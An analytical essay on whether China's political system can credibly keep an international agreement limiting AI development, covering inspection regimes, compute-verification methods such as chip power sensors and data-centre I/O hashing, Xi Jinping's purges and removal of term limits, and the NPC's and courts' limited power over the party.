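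| Inspections | Monthly chance of detecting secret work | Gain from attacking a host with few secrets near the sites | Gain from attacking a host with many secrets near the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only satellites and spies | 30 percent | −20 | −20 |
| Scheduled visits to declared sites | 50 percent | −16 | −5 |
| Short-notice visits to declared sites | 70 percent | −12 | +8 |
| Visits to any site at any time | 95 percent | −4 | +30 |

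Scheduled visits are enough when the weapon is slow to develop, and either host can safely accept them. A weapon that can be developed quickly requires visits to any site at any time, which only the host with few secrets can safely accept. No level of inspection works for the host with many secrets, because any level below 94 percent leaves it free to cheat, while short-notice visits or anything more intrusive invite an attack.

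Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, some level of inspection would always work, however tempting the weapon. With perfect detection, the other side would see the work begin and respond at once, so a cheater would do no better than it would have without an agreement.

Early detection also lowers the gain from a breach. In the earlier example of the party-state dominated by one man, cutting that gain from 10 to 8 would bring it below the expected penalties of 8.9, so the state would keep its promise even though nobody at home could punish its leader. For AI, however, the other side would also need time to respond. A government that had broken up its research teams to honour the agreement might take months to rebuild them.

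### Arms control with and without inspectors

In the history that Coe and Vaynman examine, the type of regime matters less than one might expect. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain, a democracy, resisted them to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were.

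The Soviet Union remained a single-party regime throughout the Cold War, yet the agreements it would accept varied with the method of inspection. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement because satellites had by then made missile silos easy to count.

Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any place and time. The Soviet government refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited visits, and a sensor at one factory showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. But Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985, so better inspections may not fully explain the agreement.

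In Iraq the two requirements could not both be met. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and the CIA had used earlier inspections to gather intelligence while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

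These cases are good evidence about why governments sign some arms agreements and not others, but much weaker evidence about how often governments keep the ones they sign, or whether dictatorships break inspected agreements more often than democracies do.

### What a closed state can hide

Coe and Vaynman's own argument also implies that the type of regime matters. They compare a state that has a free press and privately owned sites with one that censors the press and lets the army run the sites. Outsiders already know a great deal about the open state, so they need fewer inspections, and inspectors have fewer secrets to discover. They need to inspect the closed state more, and it has more to fear from inspections. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect open states to reach arms agreements more easily with one another, but they leave that prediction for others to test.

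Even without a treaty, journalists and whistleblowers can expose some of what inspectors would look for. An engineer in a democracy who learns of a forbidden AI project can go to a reporter or a legislator, and can sue if her employer dismisses her. In a state without free media or independent courts, she would have few safe ways to tell anyone. Outsiders learned much of what they did about Iraq's hidden weapons programmes in the 1990s by luck, because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

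Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. The table shows how much depends on their willingness to talk. The percentages in the column headings are invented, and each person is assumed to decide alone.

| People who know about the breach | Each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it | Each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it |
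|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 percent chance that someone does | 26 percent |
| 30 | 26 percent | 3 percent |

A government that frightens its engineers and keeps a project small can be nearly sure that none of them will reveal it. Democracies can classify projects too, and Baker and colleagues note that leading AI companies have sometimes suppressed whistleblowers, so the two kinds of regime differ in degree. That difference may also shrink as AI systems do more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a project.

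Those who think verification can replace open institutions point to the SALT talks, where satellites provided information that Soviet newspapers could not. Governments can also agree to let inspectors create some of the missing openness. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government could regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the foreign inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the government could not tell who had reported something. They admit, though, that this might fail if the government made a determined effort to pick loyal staff and limit what each of them knows.

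### What outsiders could check in AI

AI is harder to monitor than missile silos because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Baker and colleagues therefore say inspectors must check both that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is and that it has no undeclared large-scale computing. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The table summarizes the main options.

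| What to check | Main methods | State of the methods | Needs the host government's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of large data centres | Satellite images, suppliers' records, spies | Usable now, but can miss underground or disguised sites | Mostly not |
| Location of advanced chips | Hard-to-forge identity numbers, cameras, visits | Possible in outline, but needs a new tracking system | Yes |
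| What declared chips are doing | Power sensors, devices that record network traffic, security features in the chips | Early tests and designs | Yes |
| Whether a training run matches its description | Repeating parts of it on computers that both sides trust | Needs more research | Yes |
| What staff know | Interviews, protected reporting | Usable now, but reliability is unclear | Yes, apart from spies and defectors |

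*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why most proposals concentrate on large training runs. A rule against dangerous AI would be better, but researchers don't yet understand the dangers well enough to write one that inspectors could check. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would put permanent monitoring in declared data centres. It would also allow limits on how fast chips exchange data. Chips under these limits could still run existing AI systems, but it would be hard to train large new ones on them.

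Recent work has made some of these checks look more practical. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that a chip drew while it was idle, running a model or training one. A program that had learned only the permitted patterns flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between permitted work and hidden training, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

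However, the method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while making that recording, the monitor can later miss the same activity. The test also shows what a sensor can do once it is attached to a chip, and the host government has to allow it to be attached.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a data centre as hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the codes. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, this could let inspectors check compliance without learning much else. But the method covers only data centres that inspectors know about, and it doesn't settle which kinds of work an agreement should forbid.

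Training spread across many small sites would be much harder to find. Even a well-monitored limit would weaken over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable systems with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that the technical checks can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western scholars, also says that the available methods vary in maturity and need further tests.

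Most methods that could show what a chip is doing depend on the host government's cooperation, which it can withdraw. Other governments could treat a refusal as evidence of cheating, as they often do with nuclear inspections. This is risky because a frightened government may refuse even when it has nothing to hide, as Iraq's did. China would find inspections easier to accept at commercial data centres than at ones its army also used.

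### What would show that verification is enough

Historical evidence would support this case if closed states had cheated no more often than democracies on arms agreements with equally strict inspections. Few such agreements exist, and governments that accept strict inspections may be the ones that already intend to comply. Stronger evidence would be a state that kept an inspected agreement after its leader had freed himself from anyone who could punish him, even though cheating had become more tempting.

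Governments could learn a good deal about verifying AI limits from trials in which China and the United States each try to hide a training run from the other's inspectors, using every means available to a state, including false baseline recordings and hand-picked staff. If a forbidden run takes four months and a rival needs three months to respond, the inspectors would have to find it within the first month, as reliably in China as in the United States, and without help from journalists. They would also need to show that they could give enough warning if the host expelled them halfway through.

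Other governments would then have to act on what the inspectors found. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to confront countries that break arms agreements because it wants to protect the arms control process. A leader with nobody to fear at home would notice that reluctance, and better sensors would do little to deter him.

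## Can anyone in China hold Xi Jinping to a promise?

If senior officials in China could remove Xi Jinping for breaking a promise, other governments would not have to rely on inspections alone. The party had adopted rules to stop anyone from ruling as Mao Zedong had, and fifteen years ago many specialists thought those rules really constrained China's leader. Xi has since broken nearly all of them, and scholars disagree about whether they ever had much force.

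### The rules after Mao

Mao led the party until he died in 1976. He had turned on two of his intended successors, and his colleagues had failed to stop the Cultural Revolution. Deng Xiaoping and the other survivors wanted to prevent this from happening again. According to *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), by Susan Shirk, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, they introduced fixed terms, term limits and a mandatory retirement age, moved some authority from the party to government agencies, and held party meetings regularly. The main change was to succession, and Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each handed over power while still alive. Fukuyama wrote in *China's 'bad emperor' returns* that such rules had made China different from virtually all other dictatorships.

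| Rule | How it worked before Xi | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Two terms for the president | The 1982 constitution allowed two consecutive five-year terms | The NPC abolished the limit in March 2018, and Xi began a third term in March 2023 |
| Retirement age | From 2002, Politburo members aged 68 or over stepped down at the next party congress | In 2022 Xi stayed on at 69 and General Zhang Youxia at 72, while Premier Li Keqiang left at 67 |
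| Collective leadership | Each member of the Politburo Standing Committee ran his own field, and the general secretary was first among equals | The party named Xi its "core" in 2016, and since 2017 Politburo members have had to send him a written report on their work each year |
| Orderly succession | The party promoted a successor years in advance | The party promoted no successor in 2017 or 2022 |
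| Safety for retired leaders | The party did not prosecute former Standing Committee members | A court jailed Zhou Yongkang, the former security chief, for life in 2015 |

Only the first of these rules was in the constitution, and it covered the presidency, the least powerful of Xi's three offices. The general secretary and the chairman of the Central Military Commission never had a term limit. The retirement age for top leaders was a custom, and it was used against rivals from the start. In 1997 Jiang used an age limit of 70 to retire a rival, Qiao Shi, although Jiang himself was 71. He also kept the military chairmanship for almost two years after giving up the party leadership. Deng had picked both Jiang and Hu, so the 2012 handover was the only one to a leader he had not chosen.

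### How Xi removed the limits

Xi began with moves that other leaders supported. In The Diplomat's *Carl Minzner on China's Post-Reform Era* (2018), the legal scholar Carl Minzner describes how Xi first won backing for the conviction of Bo Xilai, a rival politician, and for a campaign against corruption, and only later targeted Zhou Yongkang and extended the campaign to the army. Xi's first term closely fits Svolik's account of how rulers outgrow their allies.

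The party leadership announced on 25 February 2018 that it wanted to abolish the presidential term limit, a move that ChinaFile's *Xi Won't Go* (2018) called a surprise. Two weeks later the NPC approved the change by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. The two-term limit on the premier stayed in place.

Xi did not need this amendment to remain in power, since he could have kept his party and military posts and given the presidency to somebody else. Some commentary at the time, including Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*, played the amendment down for that reason. But officials who want to stop a leader from overstaying need a moment when all of them can see that he has done so, and the term limit had provided one at the end of a second term. The near-unanimous vote is hard to interpret, because some delegates may have agreed that China needed a stronger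 leader and others may have been afraid. As ChinaFile's *Who Really Haunts Xi Jinping, Mao or Gorbachev?* (2018) pointed out, outsiders could not tell who in the leadership had championed the change, opposed it or kept silent.

In October 2022 Xi took a third term as general secretary. Three of his six colleagues on the new Standing Committee, Li Qiang, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, had previously worked under him. In November protests broke out in several cities against the harsh "zero-COVID" controls that Xi had championed, and the government abruptly dropped them. ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023) argued that that October's party congress had left him with a base strong enough to survive such errors, though some observers thought he was losing his grip. He suffered no visible penalty within the party. This is one of the few cases in which a Chinese leader has publicly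 staked his reputation on a policy and then reversed it, although many officials were probably glad to see it end.

### Purges in the army and the Central Committee

The Central Military Commission that took office in 2022 had seven members. Xi and one general remain.

| Member in 2022 | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | In office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, expelled from the party in September 2026 |
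| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expelled in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from 2023 | Dismissed in October 2023, expelled in June 2024, given a suspended death sentence in May 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Investigated and expelled together with Zhang Youxia |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, expelled in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Promoted to vice chairman in October 2025 and to the Politburo in October 2026 |

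Zhang Youxia's fall surprised outsiders most. His father and Xi's had served together in the civil war, and Xi had kept him on past the usual retirement age. In mid-2025 overseas commentators were speculating that Zhang had become the real power in Beijing and was pushing Xi aside. About six months later he was under investigation. A foreign government that had relied on those rumours would have greatly overestimated the ability of Xi's colleagues to restrain him.

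Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports the official charges that the two generals formed self-serving cliques, were disloyal to the party and took bribes for arranging promotions. The bribery may well be real. But generals who wanted to restrain their leader would also have to form a group and withhold their loyalty, so the charges serve as a warning to other officers not to try.

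The party has expelled civilians too. The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and confirmed 33 expulsions. *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), the official communique published on the army's news site, 中国军网, lists them by name. Sixteen of the 33 cases came from the Central Military Commission. Those expelled included Zhong Shaojun, who had been Xi's personal aide for years; Liu Jianchao, who had run the party's relations with foreign parties and whom many diplomats had expected to become foreign minister; and Jin Zhuanglong, the former head of the industry ministry, which helps to regulate AI. Foreign negotiators therefore have reason to doubt that the officials they deal with will still be in office when a dispute arises.

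The meeting had the lowest attendance of any such session in decades, according to *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026). In the article, Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimates that the party has expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members since 2022, which is unprecedented since Mao's time. Spread evenly over four years, that is about a 5 percent risk of expulsion per year for each member.

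Formally, the committee elects the party's leaders and could dismiss the general secretary by a two-thirds vote. In practice, those leaders have been removing the committee's members. In October, the committee approved 33 expulsions that the Politburo had already decided.

A vote against Xi would be extremely hard to organize. The 162 full members who attended and the ten alternates promoted at the meeting make 172, so a two-thirds majority would need 115 votes. The organizers would have to sound out many colleagues without the police finding out, and they could expect little mercy if they failed. Molotov was only made an ambassador after he tried to depose Khrushchev in 1957, but in May 2026 a Chinese military court gave two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, death sentences with a two-year reprieve (Xinhua, *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with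 reprieve for graft*, 2026). The court convicted them of bribery, not plotting, but the leader could have a similar case built against many senior officials.

Purges on this scale may not be a sign of strength, because a ruler with nothing to fear from his generals has less reason to remove them. In Magaloni's model, officials who no longer expect loyalty to protect them have more reason to plot, so the purges may also endanger Xi. Most of the men he has removed were his own appointees, which must worry the rest. The evidence shows that Xi can remove any one of his colleagues. We don't know whether he could survive a joint move by many of them, because none has visibly been tried.

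### Preparing the 2027 congress

The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, and the selection of delegates has begun. Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026) reports that 38 electoral units will choose 2,360 delegates, with over 15 percent more candidates than seats. At least 13 percent of the candidates must lose, so the election is not a complete formality. But the instructions require officials to put political standards first and examine each candidate's political stance before anyone votes. Xi presided over the leadership meetings that set these requirements, so he has a large influence over which delegates are chosen. Those delegates will elect the Central Committee, which is supposed to hold him accountable.

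Almost everyone expects Xi, who will be 74, to get a fourth term, the Associated Press reports in ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). The article also reports that General Zhang Shengmin, the only other member of the military commission, helps oversee discipline in the armed forces. Zhang made his career investigating other generals. Xi has no heir apparent, as the Spanish news agency EFE noted in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026).

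Acting or unconfirmed officers also appear to fill many senior military posts, although newly promoted generals have taken over important commands, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). An acting commander depends on Xi for his next appointment, so he is unlikely to challenge Xi.

### How China scores on measures of personal rule

Geddes's classification of dictatorships, which Weeks used, is based on specialists' answers to questions about each country. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later used eight of these questions to measure how far one person dominates a regime. The table paraphrases those eight and gives rough answers for Hu and Xi.

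| Question | Hu Jintao, around 2010 | Xi Jinping, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does high office depend on loyalty to the leader? | Only partly | Largely yes |
| Does he choose the members of the party's top committee? | No, he had to bargain with Jiang and other retired leaders | Largely yes, since 2022 |
| Does that committee merely approve his decisions? | No | Probably, though its debates are secret |
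| Does he personally control the security services? | No, Zhou Yongkang ran them | Largely yes |
| Does he promote officers for loyalty or purge their rivals? | Only partly, because Jiang's appointees dominated the army | Yes |
| Does he imprison officers without a fair trial? | Rarely | Yes, unless one thinks the military courts are independent |
| Has he created a new armed force loyal to himself? | No | No |
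| Did he create the ruling party? | No | No |

The evidence on the security services is mostly about who runs them. Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, was a police officer in Fuzhou when Xi led the city's party organization in the 1990s. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, worked in Zhejiang province when Xi was its party secretary. The government also used to share control of the People's Armed Police, a large paramilitary force, but since 2018 the force has answered only to the military commission that Xi chairs.

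Six of the eight answers for Xi point to personal rule, compared with none outright for Hu. However, the party is much older than Xi, still controls access to government jobs and has branches in almost every village and large company. China in 2026 therefore looks like a hybrid of a single-party and a personalist regime. Weeks counted such hybrids as personalist, the type whose threats met the most resistance in her results.

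The published measures move in the same direction but lag behind events. The index in *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) rates China as far more personalist under Mao than under his successors, but it ends in 2010, two years before Xi became leader. The V-Dem project asks experts every year how much a government bases its right to rule on the leader's personal qualities. China's rating has risen under Xi, but the question concerns the leader's image more than his control over his colleagues.

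Scores of this kind can also mislead. In 1963 an expert might have given Khrushchev a high score, since he had defeated his main rivals and led both the party and the government, yet he lost power the next year. But Xi, unlike Khrushchev, appears to control the police.

### Did the rules ever bind anyone?

The best-known case for the rules is Andrew Nathan's article *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003), written soon after Jiang handed the party to Hu. Nathan argued that promotion had come to depend more on merit and less on faction, that institutions had become more specialized, and that citizens had gained more ways to complain without threatening the regime. He also argued that succession had come to follow norms. Jiang had left the party leadership roughly when he was supposed to, and he had not chosen his successor. If Nathan was right, a foreign government dealing with China in 2003 could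 reasonably expect the Chinese leader's colleagues to have some influence over him.

Shirk also thinks the rules had real force, which is why she considers their loss so serious. Before the 2017 party congress, she wrote in *Xi Jinping's U-turn to Personalistic Rule* that she was surprised and discouraged after decades of gradual reform. Her account leaves open the possibility that a later leadership could restore the rules, making China's promises more credible.

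Joseph Fewsmith is more sceptical, arguing in *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021) that the party never became deeply institutionalized. Each leader still had to gain control by placing allies in important posts, and Hu was weak mainly because Jiang's allies surrounded him. On this view, a treaty partner would learn little from a restored term limit. It would need to know whether the next leader had rivals with their own followers in the army and the police.

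The rules collapsed quickly, which supports Fewsmith's view. Xi ended the presidential limit less than six years after taking office, with almost no open opposition. Still, a custom can have some force even if it can't stop a determined leader. For two decades ambitious officials retired at 68 without a public fight, and because of the custom everyone at least knew when to expect a departure.

Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) explains why Xi met so little opposition. Shih argues that Mao, in his later years, deliberately promoted people who could not threaten him. Some were veterans of an army whose commander had once split from Mao, so their past made them vulnerable. Others were radical writers with little experience and few supporters. After Mao's death the surviving revolutionaries returned and kept much of the real power, and the younger leaders they promoted had only thin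 networks of their own. By the time the revolutionaries died, hardly anyone in the leadership was strong enough to block Xi.

Xi's removal of Zhang Youxia, one of the few generals with combat experience and an independent reputation, fits this pattern. Shih's argument also implies that signing an agreement with such a leader is risky, because his weak allies cannot punish him while he lives and may be unable to protect his policies after he dies. Mao's radical allies lost power within a month of his death.

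Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) studies power struggles in the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao. It argues that the winners had prestige, damaging information about their rivals, and the support of the army or secret police, and that votes and popular policies mattered much less. A central case is the fall of China's four leading radicals. On 6 October 1976 Mao's successor Hua Guofeng, Marshal Ye Jianying and the commander of the leaders' bodyguards had them arrested, and the Politburo approved the arrests that night, when the four were already in custody. Even Khrushchev's victory in the Central Committee in 1957 depended, in Torigian's account, on the backing of the army and the KGB.

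If Torigian is right, the 2018 amendment changed less than Shirk believes, because no rule had been protecting anyone. The Central Committee's right to dismiss Xi would be nearly irrelevant, and the important question would be who commands his guards. That would make it hard for a foreign government to judge the penalty he faces at home for breaking a promise, since such commands are among the best-kept secrets in Chinese politics. But Torigian's argument also implies that Xi is not invulnerable, because a leader who depends on prestige can lose it, and a few people in the right posts could then act against him very quickly.

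These accounts give little reason to think that officials today would remove Xi for breaking a promise to another country. Nathan's comes closest, but it describes the party of 2003. Fewsmith, Shih and Torigian expect a leader to fall only when others have gained the power to remove him. Officials who tried to remove Xi would probably do it to save themselves, and would be very unlikely to do it because he had cheated another country.

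### What a dominant leader can still offer

A foreign government might still prefer to deal with a dominant leader, because he can overrule the people who would carry out the agreement. Hu Jintao could not always do this. In January 2011 the Chinese air force tested its new stealth fighter while the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, was visiting Beijing, and Gates said that China's civilian leaders had seemed surprised. A leader in that position might sincerely promise to limit a military technology and then find that his generals had gone ahead with it anyway.

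Xi has repeatedly imposed heavy losses on powerful companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial firm Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a very large industry. If Xi agreed to a limit on training AI systems, the heads of Chinese AI companies could not openly resist him.

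They might resist quietly. Some tutoring continued in private homes after the ban, at higher prices. Anthony Saich of Harvard told Loo that Xi may control the political centre but remains frustrated with local officials, who often pretend to comply. In the same article, Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich said that officials who fear punishment for both mistakes and inaction spend their time documenting everything and reporting the numbers their superiors want. Under an AI agreement, Xi could receive false reports of compliance and pass them on in good faith, so inspectors would be useful to him as well as to foreigners.

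A dominant leader may also stay in office for a long time, which reduces the risk that somebody else will repudiate his promise. Suppose the chance that Xi dies or becomes too ill to rule averages 4 percent a year. Over ten years, the chance is about 34 percent. If his successor were as likely to drop the agreement as to keep it, the chance that a change of leader would end it in that time would be about 17 percent. That is close to the 14 percent, over 12 years, for the well-protected democratic promise in the earlier invented example.

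These figures leave out the main danger, which is that Xi changes his mind. He can cancel an agreement with the same power that lets him impose it on generals and companies. The figures may also understate the risk from the succession. With no heir in place, several candidates might compete for the leadership, and each could try to win over the army by promising to end limits on its weapons.

So Xi's dominance does most to make a Chinese promise reliable when he wants to keep it and others in China would like to break it. It makes a promise less reliable when he is the one who wants to break it, as he likely will with a limit on advanced AI if the technology begins to offer a decisive military advantage.

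### Events that would settle the question

The 2027 congress will provide some evidence. In earlier successions, the party made the future leader a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission two or three years in advance, Hu in 1999 and Xi in 2010. Giving that post to a younger civilian would be the clearest sign that Xi had accepted a limit on his rule, especially if the new vice chairman had a following independent of Xi. Xi's retirement as general secretary would mean less if he kept command of the army, as Deng did in the 1980s.

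The choice of generals for the five empty seats on the commission would be more informative than a fourth term for Xi without an heir, which would add little to what observers already believe. If officers with independent reputations were appointed and kept their posts for several years, that would suggest Xi had begun to share power again, or had been forced to.

Stronger evidence would come from an open conflict between Xi and his colleagues. If the Politburo or the Central Committee blocked an appointment or policy that he clearly wanted, and he gave way, that would show he is more constrained than he now appears. If he kept his power after a severe failure that was plainly his own, such as losing a war over Taiwan, it would be hard to argue that anyone in China could punish him for breaking a treaty. If his colleagues removed him instead, scholars would still have to establish whether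 they had used the party's rules or the troops who guard the leadership.

Nobody will know whether Xi's promises bind a successor until Xi is gone. The best test would be whether a new leader spent several years honoring an agreement that was burdensome for China and personally associated with Xi, even though the new leader had promoted his own people and could safely have abandoned it.

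## Do China's legislature and laws bind the party?

Even if Xi's colleagues are unlikely to hold him to a promise, the law might. Officials enforce many of China's laws strictly, but most of the laws restrain people below the national leadership, such as company managers and local officials. A promise to limit AI would have to restrain the leadership and the army as well.

### The legislature's powers and its voting record

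Under the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the NPC is the highest organ of state power. It can dismiss top state officials, approve the budget, decide on war and peace, and amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote. Its Standing Committee, which has about 170 members, passes most laws and oversees the cabinet, the courts and the military commission.

In 2025 the full National People's Congress (NPC) met for only one week and its Standing Committee for only 24 days, according to Changhao Wei's *Year in Review*, published by the website NPC Observer. The full NPC has never voted down anything on its agenda, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs* (2025). It first met in 1954, and China Daily's *Stories about voting in China's political system* (2010) dates the first vote cast against a proposal to 1988.

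A bill has failed a vote in the Standing Committee only once. In April 1999 the committee considered an amendment to the Highway Law that would have replaced road fees with a fuel tax. A bill needs a majority of all members, which was 78 at the time, and the amendment got 77. Only six members voted against it, but 42 abstained and others were absent. The committee passed the change six months later.

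Lost votes are a poor measure of opposition, because a bill in trouble seldom reaches a vote. A ministry or a legislative office usually spends years drafting a bill and consulting other agencies. The Standing Committee then normally discusses it at three sessions, which takes about ten months on average. The Council of Chairpersons, a group of senior officials, decides when to put the bill on the agenda and when to hold the vote. The committee has quietly shelved four other bills for good, most recently in 2017, and has softened many more. Its 2016 law on foreign charities and advocacy groups, for example, was much milder than the early drafts.

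NPC Observer doubts that the committee still pushes back in this way. Since Xi took office, the party has repeatedly told the committee to seek the leadership's instructions on major issues, and recent votes on politically important bills have tended to be unanimous.

### Why laws take so long, and what delegates can change

China's legislature is slower to pass laws than its voting record suggests. Rory Truex's *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (abstract in NPC Observer 2018) finds that 48 percent of laws are not passed within the period set in the legislative plan, and about 12 percent take more than ten years. Truex attributes the variation in timing to divisions within the ruling coalition and sudden surges of public attention. *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* (Williamson and Magaloni 2020) describes research showing that Chinese agencies pursue some of these disputes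 through delegates, who submit proposals on their behalf.

A law to carry out an AI agreement could therefore stall for years if the industry ministry opposed it. Once passed, it might also be slow to repeal, which would make the promise a little more durable. But the delays come from disagreement below the top leadership, and a united leadership can end them. In 2020 the Standing Committee passed a national security law for Hong Kong less than five weeks after the NPC had authorized it, and the public saw the full text only after the vote.

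Truex's book *Making Autocracy Work* (2016) examines what delegates achieve when they raise complaints themselves. He traced what happened to a random sample of opinions that delegates had submitted to the people's congress of Hainan, an island province. Roughly half appeared to have a tangible influence on policy. None of the proposals in his Hainan data called for political reform. Delegates to the national congress also tended to raise the issues that people in their provinces cared about, as long as the issues were not politically sensitive.

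Lower congresses choose the national delegates, so voters cannot reward them for this, but the party can. Delegates who kept their seats in the next NPC had about 20 to 50 percent more published proposals than similar delegates who lost theirs. Truex calls the result "representation within bounds", in which the party learns about public grievances and delegates stay loyal on the policies it cares about most. A secret AI programme that broke a treaty would fall well outside those bounds, so delegates would be very unlikely to question it.

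### Who can review what the party does

Two provisions of China's constitution could conflict. Article 5 requires all political parties and the armed forces to obey the constitution and the law. Article 1, as amended in 2018, makes the party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism and forbids anyone to damage the socialist system.

Chinese courts have no power to review whether an act is constitutional, so they cannot settle a conflict between the party and the law. No statute defines the party's powers. *Ruling the Country without Law* (2022) argues that the party has deliberately left them undefined, because a law that specified its powers would also limit them. Citizens can sue party organizations over commercial deals, but not over how they use public power.

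Citizens can sue government agencies over many individual decisions, but not in the areas most relevant to promises of AI restraint. Courts cannot accept cases about state acts in defence or diplomacy, or direct challenges to government regulations, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*.

The Standing Committee can review regulations through a process called recording and review. Government bodies file their new rules, and the committee's legal staff check them against the constitution, national statutes and the party's major policies. Anyone may request a review. *Reining in Rogue Legislation*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal*, describes how the process has grown. In 2003 police in Guangzhou detained a 27-year-old migrant, Sun Zhigang, for lacking a residence permit, and he died in custody after being tortured. Three legal scholars asked the committee to review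 the cabinet regulations behind this kind of detention. The cabinet repealed the regulations a month later, but the committee never answered the scholars. By 2020 the committee was answering every properly submitted request.

Changhao Wei reports that people submitted a record 6,705 requests for review in 2025. The successful challenges he highlights all concern local bodies. Shanghai, for example, had to end its blanket ban on permanent residence for people with criminal records. The process covers cabinet regulations, interpretations by the top court and prosecutors, rules from the anti-corruption commission and local legislation, but not military regulations or the party's own rules. Because the committee also checks for consistency with party policy, the process helps the leadership control lower officials but does very little to constrain the leadership itself.

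### How a treaty becomes binding in China

The State Council would negotiate and sign a treaty on AI. If the treaty needed ratification, the legislature's Standing Committee would decide whether to ratify it, and the president would carry out the decision. Under the 1990 law on treaty procedure, the treaties that need ratification include political treaties, border treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any treaty whose parties have agreed to require it. For most other agreements, the State Council's approval is enough. A foreign government that wanted the stronger commitment of a ratified treaty could therefore ask for a clause requiring ratification. A joint statement by two leaders goes through none of these steps.

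Ratification also makes a treaty formally harder to leave. The Standing Committee must decide on abrogation as well, so a Chinese president has less formal freedom to withdraw than an American one. The committee would almost certainly approve a withdrawal if the leadership asked, but it would have to make a formal decision. The leadership seems to care about legal form, since Xi had the constitution amended in 2018 when he could have found ways around it. The need for a formal decision might give other governments some warning of an open withdrawal, but not of a secret breach, which requires no vote.

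China's constitution does not settle whether a ratified treaty or a statute prevails when they conflict. The Supreme People's Court has told judges how to apply treaties in commercial cases with a foreign element, but a limit on military AI would never come up in such a case. Carrying out a treaty therefore depends mostly on the government writing domestic rules to match it.

The main recent statute on the subject, the Foreign Relations Law, has been in force since July 2023 and commits China to fulfil its treaty obligations in good faith. But it also provides that applying a treaty must not harm the country's sovereignty, national security or public interests, and it places foreign relations under the party's leadership. An official who wanted to ignore an AI limit could easily call it a threat to national security. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in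 1997, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. China's partners could rightly protest on that basis, but nobody inside China could expect to win in court with the same argument.

### China's AI rules and whom they bind

China has regulated AI services earlier and in more detail than the United States. The table shows the main measures in force or pending in late 2026.

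| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Providers of AI services to the public in China, and to some extent their users | Companies and laboratories that develop models without offering them to the public |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | Amendment in force since 1 January 2026 | Owners and managers of networks, including government bodies | Military networks, for which the Central Military Commission makes its own rules |
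| General AI law | Under study as of spring 2026 | Nobody yet | Everyone |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft published on 16 October 2026 | Anyone who transfers the listed technologies abroad | Development and use inside China |

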